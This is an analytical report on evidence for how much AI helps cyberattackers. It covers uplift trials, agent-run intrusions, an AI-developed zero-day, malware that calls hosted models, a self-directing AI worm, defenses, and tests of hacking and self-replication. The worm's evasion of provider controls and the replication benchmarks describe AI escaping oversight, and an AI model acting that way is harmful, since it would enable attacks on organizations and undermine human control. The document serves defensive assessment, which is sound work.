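Vendors' findings can be true even when they serve the vendor's commercial interests, but those that run against those interests deserve more trust. Fetterman reported finding far fewer cases than he expected while Talos was launching a toolkit for tracking them, although more cases would have made the toolkit look more necessary. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and still reports that most AI-enabled activity added to familiar methods. For the same reason, Unit 42's finding that few samples reached customers deserves more trust than its statement that its products blocked every attempt.

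Palo Alto Networks and Google both investigate break-ins for clients, and they could produce a much better estimate from records they already hold. They could sample those investigations at random and record whether the attacker used AI during the intrusion, did not, or left too little evidence to tell. The last group might be the largest, because agent-run intrusions leave so few traces.

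## How much does it help attackers?

Even a perfect count of attacks involving AI wouldn't show how much difference the AI made. APT28 used a language model in its LAMEHUG malware, but a list of ordinary commands would probably have stolen the same files. The most informative controlled trial so far found no statistically reliable benefit from giving people AI chatbots. The participants used models from 2025, though, and when the same research team gave the same challenges to an AI agent in 2026, it solved all of them. Evidence from real attacks is more plentiful but harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without AI.

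### Compared with what?

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the other tools available. Those tools are already good, and include search engines, published exploits and free programs that automate much of a break-in. A criminal who asks a chatbot how to use a standard scanning tool may save only the few minutes it would have taken to find the manual.

The size of the uplift also depends on what AI the attacker could use instead. A new hosted model might help a great deal compared with no AI, but hardly at all compared with an open-weight model that anyone can download. A company deciding whether to restrict its model needs to know how much more it helps attackers than the open-weight model does.

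AI can help in at least four ways, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

| Kind of uplift | What changes | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An attacker finishes the same attack sooner | Timed attempts at one task, with and without AI |
| Scale | An attacker handles more targets | Victims per operator, compared with similar operators who don't use AI |
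| Skill required | People with less training can carry out the attack | Novices with AI completing tasks that novices without it can't |
| Best result attainable | The strongest attackers can do something new | Experts with AI succeeding where equally well-resourced experts without it fail |

Help with one step of an attack matters only if that step was holding the attacker back. If Halstead and Righetti are right that the scarcity of elite exploits is what prevents another WannaCry, a model that writes the rest of the worm in an hour does little to make such an attack more likely.

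### The RAND trial

Controlled trials of hacking with AI are scarce. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the main one from RAND, a research organization. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges that made up three complete attack chains. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the rest worked without AI.

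Most differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

With about 78 people on each side of the trial, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can be as large as 16 percentage points, and it is larger within one skill group. The trial was therefore too small to distinguish a fairly large benefit on the easiest chain from luck. The result on the harder chains is more reliable, because if chatbots had brought those chains within reach of most participants, even a trial of this size would have shown it.

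Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going. If that is right, chatbots may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than the number who complete them.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither result was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out people who didn't finish, so if AI kept some weaker participants from giving up, the finishers with AI and those without it would differ in ability.

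Safeguards reduced the benefit somewhat. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model that doesn't refuse would not lose time on these follow-ups.

A trial can also understate uplift if its control group gets help from AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI-generated answers and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Some researchers try to limit the control group to online resources that were available in 2023. Hacking trials face the same problem, and it will get worse as AI becomes harder to avoid.

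### From chatbots to agents

Four weeks after RAND published the trial, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported results from giving the same challenges to Claude Code, using two Claude models that were publicly available in April 2026. The human participants had eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20 for all of them.

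The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete the challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it on novices. A beginner might not notice that a process has hung, or might ask for the wrong thing. The reported times and costs may also be a little too low, because one model found and used another model's progress on the same target.

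Even so, this is the best evidence that AI has reduced the skill an attack requires. In 2025 a novice with a chatbot had to understand its advice and carry it out, which most novices couldn't do, whereas an agent does both. The harness may therefore be as important a difference between the two studies as the newer models, but the follow-up changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated.

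RAND's practice machines had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That seems likely for a neglected server on the open internet, but the challenges provide no evidence about a company that monitors its network. The researchers call for tests with active defenders and note that AI may be helping defenders too.

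### Do beginners or experts gain more?

A large hacking contest suggests the opposite of RAND's trial. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) summarizes results from NeuroGrid, a three-day competition with 36 challenges. The organizer, Hack The Box, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. AI helped experienced teams a good deal, but less-skilled teams did worse with it.

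Teams decided for themselves whether to use agents, so those that did may have differed in motivation, money or ability. Hack The Box also sells security training, and its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, addresses the executives who buy it. Still, directing an agent plausibly took skill at the time. A beginner may follow an agent down a dead end that an expert would recognize. RAND's results don't really contradict this, since its larger estimate for novices could have been due to chance. If agents now need less correction, the experts' advantage in using them should shrink.

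*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares autonomous agents with people who used AI on the same challenges in a university competition. The organizers had commissioned the challenges for the event, so no model could have seen the answers. The comparison measures how much a person adds to an AI, rather than how much the AI helps the person, as an uplift trial does. This is also useful to know, because if people add very little, attackers have less reason to stay involved.

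### An AI-developed zero-day

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A group of prominent cybercriminals planned to use it against many targets. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google worked with the tool's maker to fix the flaw and may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

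Google has high confidence that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its evidence is stronger for the writing, because the script has a textbook layout, tutorial-style comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google argues that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption about whom the program should trust, which conventional scanning tools tend to miss. That makes discovery by a model plausible, though human reviewers find such mistakes too.

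If Google is right, AI did work that would otherwise have required a competent vulnerability researcher. In that case, it either saved the criminals time or reduced the skill they needed, depending on how good they already were. This isn't evidence that AI raised the best result attackers can achieve, because they were finding flaws of this kind long before they had language models.

In the same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group says the North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the resulting collection would be impractical to manage without AI. This claim about scale is one of the few in the field evidence that address what an attacker could have done without AI, but it is Google's judgment rather than a measurement.

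### VoidLink

VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux cloud servers, is the most striking field evidence on development speed. Check Point Research reported in January 2026 that a single developer had apparently built it with an AI coding assistant. The developer's exposed planning documents described up to 30 weeks of work for three teams, but the program reached about 88,000 lines of code in under a week.

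The project probably went much faster than one person could have managed alone, but we can't tell from these documents how much faster. Those figures imply an enormous uplift if taken literally, but a model drafted the plan, so the 30 weeks is only a chatbot's estimate of how long people would take. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since models tend to write a lot of them.

VoidLink's developer also seems to have known the field well. The FunkSec group also had help from a model, but its ransomware mostly failed to work. Two programs are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast is consistent with the Hack The Box result, in which AI in 2025 helped people who could already do the job.

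### What banned users asked Claude to do

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

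Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations more easily, but the score doesn't measure that. Up to 35 of the 100 points depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, so the average would rise if attackers who were more dangerous started using Claude, even if Claude gave attackers no more help than before. The authors acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to map, so if Anthropic's investigators became better at documenting live break-ins, more of those would have entered the sample.

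Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop malware or other capabilities, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. AI therefore helped mostly with preparation rather than with work inside a victim's network. This changed slightly during the year, as requests for help with developing tools fell by 12%, while one technique for exploring a victim's accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common. We can't tell whether so few accounts used Claude for lateral movement because it wasn't useful there, because it refused, or because attackers preferred to do that part themselves.

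Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. We'd expect this if AI let unskilled people do dangerous things. However, Claude graded skill from each account's prompts and use of tools. Errors in those grades would weaken any correlation, and an expert who gives an agent short, lazy instructions may look like a beginner.

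### Faster break-ins without malware

The security company CrowdStrike publishes the best-known figures on attackers' speed. Its 2026 threat report puts the average breakout time, from an attacker's first access to the first move to another machine, at 29 minutes for criminal intrusions. At Capita, the equivalent step took about four and a half hours.

AI may have contributed, but the average had already fallen from 62 minutes in 2023 to 48 in 2024, before any documented case of an agent running an intrusion. Attackers can also speed up this step with ordinary scripts, or by buying a stolen password that already works on several machines. Better detection could also change the average by adding quick intrusions that CrowdStrike would once have missed. The figure would be far more useful if CrowdStrike published separate averages for intrusions with and without signs of AI.

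The same report classes 82% of detections as malware-free, meaning the intruder relied on things like stolen credentials and legitimate administration tools. An AI agent working from the attacker's side would often produce such a detection, but so would a person with a stolen password. The share was already about 75% in 2023. The figure shows that searching for malicious files isn't enough to defend a network, but it doesn't measure AI use, let alone how much AI helps attackers.

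### Twenty-two zero-days in one month

A rise in zero-days might suggest that AI is helping attackers find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 90 for 2025, and the annual totals for the previous four years were between 60 and 100. The August count was therefore almost a quarter of the total for 2025.

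The rise before August may have been smaller than this suggests. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) already covered January to August, and that its monthly average was also 11. If that average includes August's 22, the other seven months averaged between nine and ten, only a little above 2025, and most of the increase came from August.

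The month was still unusual. If zero-days arrived independently at an average of 11 a month, we'd expect to see 22 or more about once in 440 months. Such months are probably more common than that, because zero-days don't arrive independently. Attackers often combine several flaws in one operation, and a single investigation can add all of them to the count.

Google's count includes a zero-day whether or not AI helped anyone find it, so the number could have risen for several reasons other than AI helping attackers. Investigators may have become better at noticing exploitation. Defenders are also using AI to find far more flaws, and they may discover that attackers were already using some of them. Attackers who expect defenders to find their zero-days soon have a reason to use them now rather than save them, in which case AI would have changed their timing without making them more capable.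 A monthly count also depends on which month analysts assign each case to. One high month isn't enough to choose between these explanations, but several more would make chance and reporting less likely.

Attackers have also been exploiting more flaws that already have patches. Markovic gives Google's total as 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose from about 11 to about 18, and if the total includes all the zero-days, they account for roughly three of the seven extra flaws a month. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published attack code, which is the method behind exploit_agent. This would help attackers by making them faster, since the flaw is already public and they are racing the organizations that have to install the patch.

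Defenders' use of AI can indirectly help attackers. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. These groups may not have used AI themselves.

### Hundreds of exploits, few of which worked

On 21 October 2026, vendors patched two serious flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

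The day after the patches were released, more than 41 million internet-facing services were still running affected versions. Yet dozens of experts told Greig (2026) that no attempt to exploit the bug had succeeded by 23 October (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck said many of the exploits were "garbage and nonfunctional". Even the better ones worked only in test setups that lacked the normal protections. McIntyre's own team built an exploit that overcame a major protection, which he described as far from trivial.

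By 26 October, decoy servers run by a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In the same article, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse when reading these numbers: a large number of attempts, an exploit that works on one particular server, and mass exploitation across many different servers. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 break-ins on decoys, but had deliberately made those decoys easy to break into. Sophos and Unit 42 had each withdrawn an early report of a successful attack.

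Some attacks did succeed. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. The attackers appear to have had ties to China. The public account doesn't show whether AI helped them, and they were probably not the people flooding the internet with broken exploits.

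PHP2Shell is an extreme case of a wider pattern. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with roughly 20,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck now accepts about 45% of those on GitHub as genuine, down from about 51%. It most often rejects entries because they contain no exploit code, and many of these are AI-written summaries.

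But the noise can hide a real increase. If GitHub submissions grew at the same rate as the whole collection, the number that VulnCheck accepts would be up by about a fifth, despite the lower acceptance rate. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who tests each attempt automatically and keeps the one that works. Most of the PHP exploits look as if someone asked a model for an exploit and published the answer without testing it. A harness that runs the code and returns the errors to the model can turn some of these failures into working exploits.

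### The case for hype

Sceptics can point out that attacks have not risen in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. Its researcher Patrick Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", The Next Web reports. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, nearly the same number as in 2024.

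Rapid7, another security company, found that disclosures of high-severity flaws doubled in a year, from 4,268 to 8,539, while confirmed exploitation fell slightly, to 40 flaws. Its vice president Christiaan Beek told Cyber Daily that "finding a candidate bug isn't the same as weaponising an exploit". Recorded Future, by contrast, reported a 34% rise in exploited flaws for the first half of 2026. The companies disagree on whether exploitation is rising, which makes it hard to attribute a change to AI.

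These figures count against the idea that AI has already given attackers many new ways in. They are much less informative about the scale of attacks, because they count flaws rather than victims. An attacker who uses AI to exploit one known flaw at a thousand organizations instead of ten adds nothing to the total. The figures are also little help in measuring what attackers discover themselves, since researchers and software companies presumably found most of the 1,061 flaws and reported them for repair. The VulnCheck data end in June, and CyberScoop notes that several of the largest AI bug-hunting programs started only in April or May. VulnCheck also found that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner after publication.

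### The case that the uplift is real

The best argument that agents help attackers substantially combines the RAND agent test with the agent-run intrusions. In early 2026 a publicly available agent completed attack chains that almost no one in the trial had managed, for a few dollars each. Criminals were soon using agents in the same way against real organizations, as in the six-hour operation Google reported and the thefts by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate. Neither criminal case has a control group, and criminals could already automate credential theft before AI. But conventional scripts stop at systems their author didn't plan for, while the agents in the six-hour operation fixed problems as they came up.

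This evidence suggests that language models let attackers operate at a larger scale and reduce the skill needed to attack poorly defended systems. They have probably made attackers faster too, though attackers were already getting faster without them. Unit 42's malware records are too old to be evidence against any of these effects.

It is much less certain whether AI has raised the limit of what attackers can achieve. The May zero-day was within the reach of a competent human, and the intrusions that Anthropic and Google describe mostly relied on stolen credentials, common tools and known flaws. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as nearly as good as the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker could run many copies of a model like that at once, which might achieve things that no existing team could, but there is no public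 case of this.

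## What still stops or exposes it?

Most defenses that work against AI-driven attacks are ordinary ones, such as limiting which machines can connect to each other and cancelling stolen passwords quickly. A company that hosts a model can also cut off malware that depends on it, and defenders can look for the evidence that a program calling a model usually contains. Cutting off access will help much less if capable models come to run on ordinary computers. The ordinary defenses would still work, but many organizations respond too slowly to get the full benefit from them.

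### Cutting off the model

Malware that calls a hosted model needs a working account, which the provider can close. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX, the dropper that was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code. Google DeepMind also changed Gemini and its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, so that they would refuse such requests. Google gives no test results for the change. It later took similar action against PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor.

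We can't tell whether either action stopped an attack in progress, because PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device and PROMPTSPY has no confirmed victims. MalTerminal is a clearer example of how easily malware that depends on an outside service can fail. It relied on an OpenAI service address that has since gone out of use, so it presumably stopped working whether or not anyone at OpenAI knew it existed.

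Cutting off access to the model disables only the part of the malware that needs it. LAMEHUG could collect nothing without a model, but QUIETVAULT's conventional code would still steal access tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group says PROMPTSPY's developers expected defenders to block parts of their infrastructure and prepared for it. Google's Play Protect, which is on by default on Android devices with Google's services, protects against known versions of the whole program, so it should help a phone's owner more than disabling the account used to reach the model would.

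Attackers' queries can also give providers information that victims don't have. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its command-and-control server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, these details helped Google disrupt the group's wider campaign. The group was using Gemini to develop malware, so the same mistake could expose attackers whose finished malware never calls a model.

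Closing accounts doesn't keep attackers out permanently. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in its study of malicious hacking, but the banned users may get access another way. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to freely available hacking frameworks, combined with either cheap open models or access to hosted models through illegal resellers.

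Withdrawing a harness has worked less well than disabling accounts. ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing, appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Its developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), copies continued to spread, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers. ARTEX has no model of its own, so model providers have some control over it, but no single provider can disable it because it works with models from several companies.

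### Traces in the file

Talos built its CAIRN toolkit on the idea that a program needs some way to communicate with a model, and that this leaves recognizable traces in the file. CAIRN uses up to 24 filters to search existing records about files for these traces, which Fetterman calls "cognitive artifacts". It then links samples that share features, so one suspicious program can lead an analyst to others by the same developer.

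Unlike a conventional signature, CAIRN can find a program that nobody has reported, as it did with CLOSEDQUORUM. The method is also quick and safe, since the analyst doesn't handle live malware. However, a trace shows only that a program is related to AI, so CAIRN also looks for signs of the program's purpose.

CAIRN is a research tool and doesn't protect individual computers. It can find only files that have reached a collection it searches, and an agent working from the attacker's side may leave no such file. Fetterman's view that developers of AI-integrated malware will "inevitably" leave traces may be too strong, because Talos has published the toolkit and those developers can read it too. One of CAIRN's filters looks for programs that run a model locally, so this kind of search could remain useful after malware stops depending on a model provider.

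### The same behavior on the machine

Ransomware has to encrypt files whether a person or a language model writes it, and behavioral detection looks for actions like this rather than for particular code. FunkSec's ransomware, which a model probably helped to write, tried to turn off the computer's built-in antivirus and delete backup copies, as much human-written ransomware does. The fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organizations looked legitimate in an initial file check. Unit 42 says its behavioral checks still flagged the app, and sandbox analysis confirmed that it was malicious.

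None of the 12 files that reached Unit 42's customers seems to have called a model while running, so they aren't a direct test of whether defenses detect malware that does. The result probably still applies to simple malware of that kind. When LAMEHUG copied documents and sent them to a server, the computer performed the same operations as if the developers had written the commands themselves.

Unit 42 also says that its products blocked every sample, but its account of FunkSec refers to alerts for "every variant that executed on an endpoint". An alert about a program that has already begun to run doesn't show that the product stopped it before it did any harm, and Capita lost data despite an early alert.

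The FBI reports that endpoint protection blocked attempts by ARTEX agents to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and permissions across a Windows network. This evidence is more informative than Unit 42's result because it comes from live intrusions into defended networks. The FBI doesn't say how many attempts there were, or whether the attackers got what they wanted by another route.

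### Fast but noisy

AI agents produce a lot of activity, and much of it looks unusual. Markovic reports that Google's analysts say current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". The FBI calls ARTEX's traffic "forensically noisy" and says it may set off alerts, but warns that defenders have little time to act on them. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

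Capita's 58-hour delay would have been far too long to stop these intrusions before the agent gained control of an important account. A company that met Capita's one-hour target might still stop some of them in time, but it would have less chance against the fastest ones.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises organizations to isolate affected machines and cancel compromised credentials automatically, then have people review the decision. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" here for agents built on existing language models, including ARTEX.) Automatic isolation makes false alarms more harmful. Isolating an office laptop by mistake is a nuisance, but isolating a hospital server could interrupt care. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends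 agreeing on containment actions and testing them in advance, which should reduce this risk.

Some attacks have succeeded despite the noise they make. CISA says it has responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. The FBI says ARTEX users stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. But these agencies mostly hear about attacks that at least partly succeeded, so we can't tell from their cases what proportion of attacks the alerts stopped.

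### A worm that chooses its attacks

One patch was enough to protect a machine from WannaCry, but not from the worm that Guan and colleagues built. If a machine has three weaknesses that their worm can use, it remains vulnerable after its owner fixes two. Some weaknesses, such as default passwords, have no patch.

Patching still removes ways in, and every machine the worm can't enter is one it can't use to attack others. But organizations may need to change the order in which they fix weaknesses. The FBI says agents can combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control, and it advises fixing the weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems rather than just working down a list ranked by severity.

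Matsuoka makes a similar argument about hidden compromises in AI agents. He looks for sets of controls that together block every route an attacker could take, because closing one route does little if another leads to the same place. On a corporate network, segmentation and control of credentials are good candidates because they can block many routes at once, including those through undiscovered flaws.

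FakeCorp's network was not segmented, and the worm copied itself to about 62% of the 33 machines. With three sealed segments of 11 machines each, the same success rate would have produced about seven copies instead of 20. The benefit would normally be smaller, because real segments are rarely sealed: staff in one part of a company usually need access to systems in another.

Segmentation could also separate the worm from its model. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies on machines without a suitable GPU send their queries to a copy that has one. Blocking those queries would leave the copies that send them unable to work out their next attack. Guan and colleagues' claim that the worm has no single point of failure holds only once it has captured several GPU machines. On a network with only one or two such machines, defenders would know which to protect first.

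Cancelling a stolen password can protect every machine it opens. This matters against the Toronto worm because the worm systematically reused credentials from one machine on others. The FBI also recommends replacing permanent credentials for software and services with short-lived ones that allow only specific tasks and expire even if nobody notices the theft. Cancelling credentials doesn't remove a copy of the worm that is already running, so defenders would still have to isolate the machine it is on.

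Together, these measures could make a worm die out even if it occasionally succeeds. An outbreak shrinks when each infection causes, on average, less than one new infection before defenders remove it. Matsuoka calculates this average for an invented example in which two types of AI agent infect each other. Without extra controls, each generation of infections is eventually about 9% larger than the last. With isolation and limits on what can persist on an infected agent, each generation is 38% as large as the last, and at that rate 100 infections would lead to about six in the third generation. Nobody has measured this average for the Toronto worm on a defended network, so the case for these defenses against an adaptive worm rests on reasoning and on experience with other attackers.

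### Which constraints weaken as models improve?

Dependence on a model provider is the constraint most likely to weaken, because an attacker with a capable open-weight model doesn't need an account. Guan and colleagues call provider-side controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm. The attacker needs hardware instead, and an ordinary office is unlikely to have a GPU as large as the one the worm's model required.

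Much smaller models can already do some of the work. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters on two narrow tasks that malware might perform after reaching a machine. In the best setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always produced working code at least once in five attempts. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeded in only 62% of single attempts would score about 99% if the attempts were independent.

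Hortea and colleagues conclude that even these models need too much computing power for widespread use in malware today, though they think this may change. The tasks they tested were also much easier than breaking into an unfamiliar machine. The study makes it more plausible that malware could soon write a few short pieces of code without a provider, but it gives little evidence about when an adaptive worm could run on an office laptop.

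Agents will probably also become quieter, because some of their noise comes from mistakes and better models make fewer. The Toronto worm gained administrator-level access in 44% of its attempts, or about 1.3 failures per success. At an 80% success rate, there would be 0.25 failures per success, so defenders would have about a fifth as many failed attempts to notice for each machine compromised. Markovic reports that Google's analysts expect attackers' frameworks to become stealthier as the models improve.

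Behavioral detection should hold up better against malware that encrypts or copies large numbers of files, because the attack requires those actions. It is less dependable against an agent that logs in with a stolen password and uses normal administration tools, though that was already true of human intruders. Segmentation and short-lived credentials should weaken least as models improve, because even a more capable model can't use a connection that doesn't exist or a password that has expired. It might, however, find a mistake in how a company has set them up.

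### Do defenders gain as much from AI?

Defenders can use the same models, and in some ways they are better placed to do so than attackers. A software company can search its own source code for flaws before releasing a product, and organizations can test their own networks without having to avoid detection. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to repair them automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group presents these as proof that AI can be a powerful tool for defenders. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch weaknesses. The FBI recommends frequent automated testing, since occasional tests by people measure only how well a network resists attackers working at human speed.

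These uses could outweigh what attackers gain, particularly where a company can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. But once a flaw is found, someone still has to check that the repair works and install it on every affected machine, and Guan and colleagues argue that this must become faster too. The NCSC says in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers but can still benefit a good deal. One likely reason for the difference is that an attacker whose agent fails can try another target, while a company whose agent makes a bad change may take down its own systems.

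Organizations will also benefit unevenly. Large software makers can afford to run agents over all their code, and their customers gain if updates install automatically. A small company with an old server and no security staff may get little help from AI, even though agents already exploit the kind of flaws on that server. Martin reports that the NCSC made a similar point in a November blog post. The weaknesses under attack aren't new, but organizations that neglect basic security now have less margin for error.

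## Do capability evaluations measure what such malware needs?

AI developers and government institutes test how well models can hack, usually around the time of release. These tests could give defenders some warning of what attackers' agents will soon be able to do. During 2026 the tests became much more like real break-ins, and the best models still passed them. But they are a better guide to agent-run intrusions than to malware. An intruder working from outside can use a strong hosted model, the kind evaluators test most. Malware that carries its own model needs a small one that can work unattended, recover from its mistakes and spread before anybody removes it. Few tests measure whether small models can do this.

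### What each kind of test leaves out

| Test | What the score records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Share of questions about hacking that the model answers correctly | Carrying out any part of an attack |
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Whether the model retrieves a hidden piece of text from a small, deliberately flawed system | Choosing a target, moving across a network, avoiding notice |
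| Vulnerability task | Whether the model finds a flaw in a program, or writes an exploit that works | Reaching that program on a victim's network, and everything after entry |
| Cyber range | How far the model gets through an attack on a network of practice machines | Usually the defenders, and any cost of setting off alarms |
| Self-replication test | Whether the model can obtain computing power, copy itself there and keep the copy running | Breaking into varied machines across a network |

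Question sets cost little to run, but they would probably have underrated the Toronto worm. The small model that Guan and colleagues used lacked specialist knowledge, which would lower its score, but the harness supplied much of that knowledge. An attacker can build a similar harness, so a model's recall of facts is a poor measure of the danger.

Capture-the-flag puzzles do require the model to act, but models have improved so fast that each set of puzzles stays informative only briefly. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). No model could complete the expert-level puzzles of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's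 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Persistence always makes sense in these puzzles because each has a solution, but a real machine may have no way in, and a model that keeps trying may only draw attention to itself.

Vulnerability tasks can be much harder. OpenAI's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires working exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered during the test.

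These results bear on Halstead and Righetti's argument that a shortage of elite exploits prevents another WannaCry. Under their definition, an elite exploit spreads without any action by a user. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser after the browser opened a file. This attack is impressive but probably wouldn't count as an elite exploit. To test whether a model could ease the shortage, evaluators would ask it for exploits against widely used network services and record how often they worked without user action.

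The best-known self-replication test is RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025. It breaks replication down into getting computing power, getting the model's own files, starting a copy and keeping it running. The strongest model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. As Guan and colleagues point out, such benchmarks don't test whether a model can spread by breaking into many different machines.

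RepliBench also covers skills that malware may not need. Some tasks involve renting computing power from a cloud company, whereas a worm takes over other people's computers. A worm's author can also give the model tools that handle part of the copying. The Toronto model often made mistakes when it tried to install itself, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools for the routine parts. A small model could therefore fail a replication test and still power a worm that came with such tools.

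### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Cyber ranges come closest to testing a whole intrusion. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company with weak defenses. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the final objective as stealing data from a protected internal database.

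AISI tested the models of late 2026 on a harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices and, unlike The Last Ones, contains no route planted by its designers for the model to find.

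| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Also completed AISI's other range of the time |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Failed every attempt |
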